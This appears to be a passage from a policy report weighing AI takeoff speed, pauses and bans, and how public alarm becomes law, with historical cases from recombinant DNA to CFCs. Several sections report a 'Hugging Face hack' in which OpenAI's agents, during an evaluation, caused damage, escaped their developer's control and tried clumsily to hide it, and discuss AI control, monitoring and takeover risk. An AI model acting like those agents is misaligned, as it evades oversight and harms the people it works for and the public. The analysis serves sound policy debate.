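In 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known sceptical account of AI's speed, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the title does not mean that AI is unimportant. (In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.)

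They distinguish inventing AI methods from using them. A laboratory may find a better method in months, but then somebody has to build products with it, people have to adopt them, and organisations have to change how they work. In the past this took decades. Electric power did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign whole factories around production lines. AI has shown a similar lag. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours.

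Progress is slowest where mistakes can cause serious harm. A sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing its predictions partly reflected what doctors had already concluded. Self-driving cars improve through a loop of practice and correction, much like the one the game-playing program AlphaZero completed in a few hours. For cars it took more than two decades, because each round had to be safe enough for real roads.

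Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject the idea of a fast takeoff. They expect AI to do a gradually increasing share of AI research, with no single moment when recursive self-improvement begins. They also say their conclusion would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the benefits and risks come mainly from deployment.

This step matters most for containment, and it seems to me the weakest, if only because an AI company is very different from a hospital.

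An AI company can use a new model for its own research immediately, without persuading patients, regulators or cautious managers. Decades-long delays in adoption would slow AI's spread through the economy, but not the feedback loop inside the company.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a very capable model still has to acquire power, meaning the ability to change its environment, and that people can prevent this. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. They would control systems with audits, monitoring, narrow permissions and automatic shut-offs, and they argue that AI should be compared with people who use AI, not with people working unaided. Scher and colleagues would deny that such measures could control a superintelligence. The two sides would still disagree about this even if they agreed on how quickly the economy adopts new technology.

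### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, governments could help hospitals and power grid operators find and fix software flaws to protect them against AI-assisted hackers. They could also improve the screening of orders for synthetic biological material to guard against bioterrorism, and both defences would work no matter who has the AI.

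They contrast this with nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so they expect enforcement to become steadily more intrusive. Nonproliferation also leaves many applications relying on a few models, so a flaw in one model could affect all the applications that use it, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

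In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepts their account of the economy but not their account of the risks. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that software has found security flaws at a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders had better access to their own systems and gained more from the tools. The transition was still rough, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

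The reply also concedes that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. But building resilience requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and utilities to act, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is not known for doing this well. A takeoff that lasted a year could move too fast for resilience, just as it could move too fast for legislation.

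Some resilience measures could make a takeoff more dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor say that open model releases would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously while preparing to change course. That advice is sensible for a technology that develops over decades, but changing course would not undo an open release, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

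### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed in 2026

The Hugging Face hack fit this account poorly, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during an evaluation and no customer had deployed them. In September 2026, AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* conceded that the original essay had given too little attention to risks during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas, such as hacking.

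The essay now supports making companies liable for what their AI agents do, spending more on AI control (safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do), and setting standards for how AI companies run themselves. It calls these standards a key way to pace frontier AI development. This report classes them as conduct rules, so the revision narrows the disagreement with Amodei but does not endorse his speed limit.

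Narayanan and Kapoor still think events support their expectation of gradual change. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, and people reacted fiercely. This is real evidence for a gradual path, though we can learn little from clumsy agents about ones that hide well. The essay leaves open whether the reaction will change how companies behave.

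Its claim that known safeguards would have prevented the hack also has uncertain implications. If OpenAI merely neglected ordinary security, better rules could fix the problem without slowing research. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit and call for less sweeping remedies. But OpenAI had strong reasons to secure its agents and still failed, which gives reason to doubt that companies would secure more capable ones.

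The economic evidence supports the normal-technology view more than the evidence from inside AI companies does. When Narayanan and Kapoor replied to Thompson, American growth was about average and unemployment was below 5%. But Anthropic reports that it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI, and Christiano expects much faster progress within a year or two as AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor did predict a gradual increase in automation, and the writer Ramez Naam sees no clear improvement on OpenAI's real research tasks, but the increase could still end in a takeoff.

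### The fear of losing to China

The Trump administration's objection to restriction concerns American leadership in AI. An order of December 2025, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says this leadership will promote national security and "dominance across many domains". Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, credits that leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order mentions theft by adversaries and "global AI dominance" but never names China. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says one purpose of the order is to keep the United States the global leader.

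In November 2025, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race, and complained about Western cynicism and regulation. He soon softened this to say that China was only just behind. Huang has a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that a limit on training would leave idle.

The order does treat advanced AI as a security problem. It requires officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. This part of the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Even if every company took part, the framework would do little to contain a takeoff,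 because it focuses on the release of models and does not limit their internal use.

The competitive argument is a strong objection to an American halt that China ignores, but it does not apply to a halt that both countries keep. It also does not apply to every unilateral restriction. A pause to secure weights and research secrets, as Christiano proposes, would serve the order's aim of preventing theft.

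The argument also depends on how much a lead matters. If AI is a normal technology, national power depends heavily on how well a country spreads it through the economy, so a few months at the frontier matter less and a short pause would do little harm. If a takeoff is near, a few months might be decisive, but the leader would also be the first to run systems that nobody knows how to control. The case for racing is therefore strongest if AI is both decisive and controllable. The Hugging Face hack, about six weeks after the order, is evidence against controllability, because an American company lost control of its own agents without any action by a foreign rival.

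### Powers that outlast the fear

Even someone who thinks AI is dangerous may distrust an alarmed government. A 2025 article in New Humanist, a British magazine, argues that fear leads democracies to adopt emergency powers, and that these laws remain after the panic has faded. Experts who believe extinction is near could treat public debate, judicial review and expiry dates as dispensable. The article praises much of the EU AI Act but notes that the Act has no firm sunset clause, which would end the law unless legislators renewed it. It also cites a 2024 report that favoured governing computing power but warned that such controls could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes.

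Narayanan and Kapoor give examples from earlier technologies. Terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped expand FBI surveillance. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some.

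But these examples don't all show that restrictions last. Congress eventually passed a much narrower version of Feinstein's bill, and courts and the executive branch rolled back the encryption rules. Biden's order on AI was revoked even faster. A frightened government can do lasting harm, but supporters of restriction have about as much reason to worry that a good rule won't last.

Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before harm has occurred, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. A capability limit would usually do the first two, but it would not have to bypass the normal process, since Congress could debate it in public, provide for appeals and require a vote to renew it. This is a reason to legislate early, because a government that waits until people are terrified is more likely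 to rule by decree.

Restriction could also concentrate control of AI. If only a few licensed companies may build powerful models, those companies and the officials who license them gain a great deal of power, and few outsiders can study the models. A halt that applies to everyone does not create privileged developers this way, and leaving companies alone might not spread power either, as Scher and colleagues point out.

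### A ban that nobody meant to be permanent

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about AI, so his worry about excessive fear attracted attention. In a 2023 interview he said there was a small but growing chance that society would overreact and never build advanced AI, which he would consider a tragedy, though he still thought at the time that people were not worried enough. He has since told New Humanist that superintelligence is "the big unlock" and that any path to a really great future must eventually pass through it. He also thinks advanced AI could help prevent other existential catastrophes.

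A temporary rule could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, for instance, could last as long as the new department was short of staff. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. During the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune these systems, so on a literal reading a developer could not retrain a faulty model to make it safer.

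Supporters of restriction usually reply that people can reverse excessive caution but not their own extinction. Suppose a halt would cut the risk of extinction by five percentage points but had a 1% chance of lasting for ever. Leaving aside the harm from delay, even someone who considered a permanent ban as bad as extinction should accept that trade. During a delay, people will die of diseases that better AI might have helped to cure. The harm would be smaller if the halt left existing models in use. On Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, organisations would need many years to absorb those models, so a pause of a year or two would forgo fewer benefits than its opponents often suppose.

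Events so far in 2026 offer little support for the fear of an accidental permanent ban. The bill has not passed, and the order in force explicitly does not impose mandatory licensing. But public opinion can change quickly, and Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original supporters in the House, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the Democrats' agenda on "day 1".

### The overhang argument

A pause might also increase the eventual danger. During the pause, companies could accumulate chips and researchers could find better methods, and developers would use all of them at once when it ended. This unused potential is called an overhang.

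Suppose that a developer's supply of chips doubles every year, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third every year, the rate Scher and colleagues estimate. The developer's effective computing power then grows sixfold a year. Without a pause, people would see models built with 6 times today's effective computation after one year and 36 times after two. If a two-year ban stopped large training runs but nothing else, the first large run afterwards could jump straight to 36 times today's level.

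| What the two-year ban covers | Growth in chips | Growth from algorithms | Jump when the ban ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 4 times | 9 times | 36 times |
| Training runs and new chips | None | 9 times | 9 times |
| Training runs and algorithm research | 4 times | None | 4 times |
| All three | None | None | None |

Even in the worst case, the 36-fold model arrives a little later with the ban than without it, because somebody still has to train it. But people lose the experience of living with the models in between, which matters a lot to anyone who, like Barnett, expects society to take warning from gradual progress.

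The jump could be smaller than 36, because companies may buy fewer chips when they cannot train on them, and researchers learn less when they cannot test ideas at scale. It could also be much larger if companies kept using existing models to improve algorithms. If this doubled the speed of research, algorithms would improve 81-fold in two years instead of ninefold, and the jump would be 324.

A ban can cover chips and research as well. The MIRI draft would prohibit the relevant research and monitor chips, while the data-centre moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed would limit where companies could put new chips. However, each extension of the ban gives the government more to inspect, which is what critics of emergency powers fear. Narayanan and Kapoor add that one breakthrough in cheap training could defeat the ban anyway, and would do more damage if nobody had invested in resilience.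 A government could use the pause to build those defences, then raise the limit one doubling at a time. It would need to keep inspecting throughout, possibly for years after voters thought the pause was over.

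## How public alarm becomes law, or fails to

The five views rest on different guesses about how legislatures respond to frightened voters. Political scientists have studied this for more than fifty years, mostly in the United States and mostly for slower dangers than AI. Their work gives fair reason to think that alarm can change the law, but much less reason to think it will do so within a year.

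### How long attention lasts

Americans seldom stay interested in one domestic problem for long. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, described a cycle with five stages.

1. A problem exists and some experts are worried, but the public pays little attention.
2. Something dramatic happens. People become alarmed, and also confident that the government can fix the problem soon.
3. They learn what a fix would cost, and that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit millions of people.
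4. They get discouraged, frightened or bored, and another issue takes their attention.
5. The problem lingers, with occasional revivals of interest. Agencies created at the height of the alarm mostly survive.

Alarm about AI in 2026 looks a lot like the second stage. The third would begin when people who use AI at work, or whose pensions depend on AI companies, found out what they would lose from a halt.

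Downs thought only some problems went through the cycle. These usually hurt a minority, often under 15% of the population, and had causes that benefited a majority or a powerful few. They were also not exciting in themselves, or had stopped being so. AI has powerful beneficiaries, but it fits the other two conditions badly. It has directly hurt few people so far, but a takeover would hurt everyone, and new systems keep it exciting. The fear might therefore outlast the usual cycle. *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reprints much of the essay, notes that the economy is the one perennial concern in Gallup's surveys of the country's most important problems. If AI destroyed many jobs, it could hold attention as an economic issue, though voters would then probably ask for rules about jobs.

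Downs relied on his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested his idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In seven of the twelve areas covered by Gallup's surveys, this activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four more it peaked in the following decade. Where they compared the periods before and after a peak, activity remained on average 66% higher afterwards.

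This is encouraging for people who expect society to react, but the measure is crude. Abolishing an agency counts as activity. More importantly, a response in the same decade as the alarm could have come eight years later.

Peters and Hogwood also noticed that some issues don't fade because new events keep drawing attention to them. The Second World War, for example, kept the public's attention. A takeoff that produced a new incident every month might also hold attention, but one that happened quietly inside a company would not.

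### What a shock does

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event, such as a warning shot, that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland, who has done much of the research, found in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he studied changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Interest groups then often fought to widen the issue or to contain it. In his book *After Disaster*, Birkland compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why only some disasters change policy. The difference depends partly on the event and partly on who is already organised around the issue.

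AI companies and campaigners are both well organised. After a serious incident, companies would probably describe it as a security lapse they had since fixed, while campaigners would describe it as a preview of something worse. Birkland's work suggests that the incident would get AI onto the agenda, but it doesn't show which description would prevail.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offered a broader theory in their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. Congress can attend to only a few issues at once, so it leaves most of them to specialists in committees, agencies and the affected industry, who tend to share a favourable view of that industry. Minor complaints change little. But if the industry's image turns bad, other committees, courts and state governments get involved. Each brings more attention, which draws in still others, and policy that had barely moved for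 decades can change in a few years. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term they borrowed from evolutionary biology.

On this theory, the weakness of AI rules so far is poor evidence about what comes next, since a burst of change could produce laws that nobody in Washington now considers feasible. But the theory doesn't predict when a burst will happen, or imply that it will come before the danger or be in proportion to it. Because the theory fits both long periods of little change and sudden change, it is not much use to someone with a one-year deadline.

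Alarm can build just as abruptly. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, argue that this can make a fear reinforce itself. Some people adopt the fear because those who voice it seem to know something, while others repeat it to win approval or avoid criticism, whatever they privately think. The more people voice the fear, the more plausible it seems to everyone else. Activists, officials and companies can try to start such a cascade.

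For AI, this predicts that alarm could spread much faster than the evidence for it and could center on a vivid but minor danger. The same social pressure can also suppress a well-founded fear, as Yudkowsky thought embarrassment did with AI. The public mood can then change very quickly once a few respected people speak up.

Kuran and Sunstein chose examples where they thought the resulting regulation did harm, so their article can't show how often cascades mislead. They acknowledge that such campaigns often do good by overcoming public apathy. Among other reforms, they propose insulating civil servants from mass demands for new rules. That might well prevent some foolish AI regulation, but it would also delay a process that may already be too slow.

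### Whether policy follows opinion

Laws tend to move with public opinion. *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) compared changes in American opinion with changes in policy from 1935 to 1979. The two often matched, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and people cared about the issue. Opinion seemed to affect policy more than policy affected opinion.

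Large changes in opinion are rare, however. The two later assembled a bigger collection, in which pollsters had repeated 1,128 questions. On 58% of those, opinion moved by less than six percentage points. Of the 556 significant changes they found, only 13% were as large as 20 or 30 points, and these usually took many years.

In 2003 the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed the published research and found that public opinion affected policy in about three quarters of the cases where researchers measured its effect. It mattered more on prominent issues, and it still mattered after researchers accounted for the influence of interest groups and elites. Burstein warned against generalising too far, since researchers mostly study issues prominent enough for pollsters to ask about.

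The best-known evidence on the other side is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (Page also worked on the earlier study). They took 1,779 poll questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. They then estimated how well the preferences of different groups predicted adoption.

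| Whose preferences | Estimated effect on its own | Estimated effect with all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens (the middle of the income range) | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites (the 90th percentile of income) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Taken at face value, the last column means that ordinary people's fear of AI would have almost no effect on policy unless the affluent shared it. Bashir (2015) doubts that the method can show this. Average and affluent Americans mostly want the same things (their preferences correlate at 0.78 even after correcting for survey error), so it is hard to tell whose wishes affected policy. He tested the method on artificial data in which average citizens had a real effect of about 0.4, more than half that of the elites. In over a fifth of the trials, the method found essentially no effect for average citizens. When the two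 groups disagreed in the original data, average citizens got their way about as often as the affluent did. The full model also explains less than a tenth of the variation in outcomes.

Bashir's criticism is persuasive, but a simpler result from the same data still holds and seems more useful here. When at least 80% of middle-income Americans favoured a change, the government made it within four years 47% of the time. For affluent Americans, the figure was 52%. Neither group could reliably get the changes it wanted because the system favours the status quo, which at present leaves AI companies free to build what they like.

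Polls find about 80% support for some AI safety rules, but the 47% figure isn't a forecast for AI. Many of the 1,779 questions concerned matters that worried few people, and real alarm should improve the odds of a law passing. Even so, taking four years to pass one would be too slow for a rapid takeoff.

### The votes in Congress

Much of this bias towards the status quo comes from procedure. A minority of senators can block most bills by filibuster, which takes 60 of the 100 senators to end. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives. In November 2026, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours worked through what these thresholds mean for AI. From January the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, which gives the following arithmetic.

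| Hurdle | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the House | 218 | None |
| Ending a Senate filibuster | 60 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | Up to 40 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

For every Democrat who defects, one more Republican is needed. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can sustain a veto, even if the other 66 and the whole House want the law.

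Wiblin thinks a bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, since several Republican senators already want action on AI. Overriding a veto would be very hard at the current level of concern, unless Congress weakened the rules until they were of little use. So he looks for ways around the veto. Congress could pass measures that almost nobody opposes, such as protection for whistleblowers, or attach AI provisions to the annual defence bill, which a president can't easily reject. Senators could hold up nominees. Committees could make company staff testify under oath about which models they are training and how much compute they are using.

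Most of this would produce conduct rules or information. The information could matter more than it seems, because a hearing can reveal a hidden danger before it causes an incident. One of Wiblin's popular measures might go further. Members of Congress dislike the idea of China stealing American models, and a law could require companies to secure their models' weights before training more powerful ones. If that took companies a long time, the law would impose a halt much like the one Christiano proposes, even though it was passed to prevent theft.

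Wiblin doesn't think the workarounds would be enough. He guesses that changing President Trump's mind or assembling two thirds of Congress would take an event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face hack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who left warning that AI could kill everyone. It might be a disabled power grid, a pandemic, or another hack, this time with signs that the AI was seeking power over the long term. He suggests that willingness to act could then be 10 or 100 times greater. Research on focusing events supports the idea that such a shock would increase willingness to act, but nobody has measured an increase of anything like that size. The shock would also have to affect Trump or the eleven Republican senators whose votes would be needed without him, so alarming ten million more Democrats would not be enough.

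### Writing the law before the shock

*Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* says that an event can open a period of intense discussion in which policy may change. Researchers who study focusing events call this a window of opportunity. The idea goes back to the political scientist John Kingdon, who saw problems, proposals and political moods as developing largely separately. A law becomes likely when all three come together, and they may not stay together for long. Legislators in a hurry will take an existing proposal, regardless of who wrote it or what problem it was meant to solve.

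Wiblin expects the period after a serious AI incident to be a poor time to think. Lawmakers have so far tried to regulate AI without getting in the companies' way, but after a bad enough shock, he expects many of them to treat interference with the companies as desirable in itself. Most would know little about AI and would need a simple message to justify their response to an angry public, and he predicts that message will be "ban superintelligence".

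A bill to match that slogan already exists. When Sanders announced it on 3 September, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban. He and Casar introduced the bill twenty days later. They have since had months to hear objections to its definition of superintelligence, with no emergency forcing a vote. Someone drafting a bill in the week after a disaster would have to settle the definition, the exemptions for safety research and the method of inspection all at once, and any mistake could stay in force for years.

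A bill drafted early, with one kind of disaster in mind, may be poorly suited to the disaster that happens. A ban on large training runs, for example, would do little about a swarm of agents built on a model that already exists. It would be sensible to have several drafts ready, including narrow ones that Congress could pass in days.

Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, opposes regulating AI now, although he thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years. He told Wiblin (2025), in *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", in that the people have an impulse and the government responds to it. This view of democracy is reasonable, and it allows for drafting laws early, since a draft bill binds nobody until voters want it enacted. It is much less compatible with a takeoff in which the first event shocking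 enough to produce that impulse is also the last chance to respond.

### From a statute to an enforced rule

These studies suggest that alarm is most likely to become law when opinion has moved a long way and stayed there, when people care enough for it to affect their votes, and when an organised group has a proposal ready. It also helps if the affluent and the affected industry are divided. Alarm about AI meets most of these conditions fairly well. The industry is openly split over pacing, and proposals exist. The effect on votes is weaker, since Wiblin estimates that AI was only the fourth or fifth most important driver of November's result. In the United States, legislation also depends on the president's consent.

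Almost all of this evidence concerns whether governments adopt policies. *Public Opinion, Public Policy, and Democracy* points out that few researchers have studied whether public opinion affects how governments carry them out. Its influence is probably weaker at that stage, because passing a law is a single public event, while enforcement takes years of inspections and budget requests, which companies will still be following after most voters have stopped. Downs gave the example of the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up early in the War on Poverty. It outlived the public's interest in poverty, and many of its programmes did some good, but it had far less money than it needed to reduce poverty decisively. An AI regulator in that position could keep its legal powers but lack the engineers to tell whether a company was breaking the law.

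If a law passed over a veto, the president who had vetoed it would still appoint the people in charge of enforcing it. Congress can reduce the law's reliance on those appointees by setting limits that take effect on a fixed date without further rulemaking, and by letting states or private citizens sue a company that breaks them. But under ordinary annual budgets, Congress would still have to vote every year to fund inspectors' salaries.

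## Technologies restricted after public alarm, and technologies that were not

Public alarm has led governments to make and enforce rules many times, over viruses, bombs, refrigerants and maize. Some of these rules held for decades, others failed, and a few achieved something rather different from what the alarmed public had wanted.

### Experiments that scientists feared

People hopeful about self-restraint cite recombinant DNA most often. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg, who had planned such an experiment himself, published a letter with ten colleagues asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most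 of the work under graded precautions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the precautions into guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter.

The guidelines matched each type of experiment to a level of laboratory security, required weakened bacteria for some of the work, and prohibited a few experiments outright. They bound only scientists with federal money, though companies mostly followed them too. Compliance was good. For example, when a team in San Francisco used a piece of DNA that NIH had not yet certified, it destroyed the results and started again. Nobody fell ill, evidence grew that the danger was small, and from 1978 NIH relaxed the rules until few remained. This was possible because few laboratories knew the technique, most of them depended on the same funder, and they lost little by waiting. Apart from the short moratorium, the guidelines mostly governed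 how scientists did experiments, and genetic engineering became steadily more powerful while the rules were in force.

The federal government also used its funding to restrict gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful in order to study it. In 2011 two teams announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for a year, but the government did not pause new funding until October 2014. That was three years after the experiments were announced and about four months after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. The pause applied to work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and officials soon exempted some projects. In 2016 NIH decided that a study of bat coronaviruses, partly carried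 out in Wuhan, fell outside the definition, a decision critics still dispute. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

A second alarm, over the origins of covid, has since led to a stricter rule. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, states that some research should not happen anywhere under any circumstances. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the policy covers any biological agent that could produce certain dangerous results, whereas earlier policies relied mainly on lists of agents, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. Critics quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear that it will leave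 the country less prepared for outbreaks. Neither the pause nor the new policy needed a vote in Congress, because a funder can stop paying for research, but that power does not extend to laboratories that fund themselves.

### Nuclear tests and nuclear power

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was much larger than expected. Fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died, and over the next few years parents in many countries learned that radioactive strontium was getting into milk. The Partial Test Ban Treaty came into force in October 1963, more than nine years after the accident. Diplomats had argued over inspections for most of that time, and a voluntary moratorium had begun in 1958 and collapsed in 1961. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then gave the American and Soviet leaders a reason to settle. The treaty was in force within a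 year because diplomats had already worked through so much of the argument.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union kept to the treaty, largely because cheating would have been obvious, since an explosion in the atmosphere leaves debris that aircraft can collect far away. The treaty left out underground tests because they are harder to tell from earthquakes, and the Soviet Union and the Western powers could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The nuclear powers have since carried out far more tests than they had before 1963, almost all underground, and have continued to design new warheads.

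The treaty ended most of the fallout that had frightened parents but did little to limit the weapons. An AI law that restricted only the release of models could fail in a similar way.

Civil nuclear power shows how much faster an existing regulator can move. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but within two months the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had ordered several reactors of similar design to shut for changes. The commission issued no new full-power operating licences for more than a year, and later required better control rooms, training and emergency plans. The rules held because nobody can build a nuclear power station in secret or run one without a licence, and utilities could burn coal instead.

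These were conduct rules, but they limited new plants by making them so expensive. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that safety oversight raised American construction costs tenfold. The decline in new plants was under way before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Costs had begun rising around 1970, and American utilities placed their last order for three decades in 1978. Existing plants mostly kept running. The effect of public alarm also varied by country. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, while France still gets most of its electricity from nuclear plants.

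### Refrigerants and modified crops

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before anyone had established what caused the hole, so they did not need complete evidence of danger to act. The protocol came into force in January 1989, three years and seven months after the report and more than fourteen years after the chemists' warning.

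The original Montreal Protocol would only have halved consumption of the main CFCs in industrialised countries by the end of the century. Governments repeatedly tightened it into a near-total phase-out, and every country eventually joined. It has held well. In 2018, monitoring data showed that emissions of one banned gas were rising. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after a crackdown. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest thought it could sell replacements. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and poorer countries got extra time and money to comply.

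Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops began with the scare over mad cow disease. In March 1996 the British government admitted that the disease had probably spread to people, and later that year the first shipments of modified American soya arrived. Europeans who had just heard officials retract assurances about beef did not trust them about soya. In June 1999, about two and a half years after the shipments, five governments said they would block new approvals, which was enough to stop them across the European Union until 2004. Europe went on importing modified soya for its livestock because the stop covered only new approvals.

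The World Trade Organization later ruled against the halt, but the wider resistance has lasted. Most EU countries now prohibit growing genetically modified crops on all or part of their territory, and EU farmers grow only one, a maize, mostly in Spain. European shoppers lost little from the restrictions because ordinary crops were just as good for them. Inspectors could also test shipments and fields for modified crops. Farmers in the Americas adopted the technology anyway. Decades of research have found no particular harm from eating the approved crops, so the European restrictions lasted without strong evidence of danger, which ought to worry people who fear an overreaction to AI.

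### Three failures

The Baruch Plan was the first attempt to contain a technology that many people thought could end civilisation. In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima caused the alarm, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, with inspections and punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The plan never came into force, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

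Public alarm did not produce an agreement to limit atomic bombs in 1946, even though only the United States could make them. The Soviet Union suspected that the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control, would lock in Soviet inferiority, and the United States would not disarm on trust. The public was frightened enough, but its fear did not resolve the dispute over which government should act first.

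The Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, came into force in March 1975. Concern about chemical and biological weapons had grown in the United States after March 1968, when thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah, apparently from nerve gas. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. The convention has no inspection system. After signing it, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people under the cover of civilian research.

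In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, some Western scientists believed them, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Harm this visible should have exposed the violation, but it was not enough. Nixon had given up biological weapons partly because he thought them of little use to a country with nuclear bombs, but Soviet leaders, who also had nuclear bombs, came to a different conclusion.

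Fossil fuels are evidence against expecting society to react in time. In June 1988 the climate scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that human activity was already warming the planet, and the story made front pages. The Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding limits on emissions, came into force almost seventeen years later, in February 2005. It limited only industrialised countries' emissions, the United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government sets its own target. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% above their 1990 level. In 1988 coal, oil and gas powered almost everything, nothing could replace them cheaply, and many rich countries and companies sold them. Restricting fossil fuels has become easier mostly where wind and solar power have become cheap.

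### Mirror life

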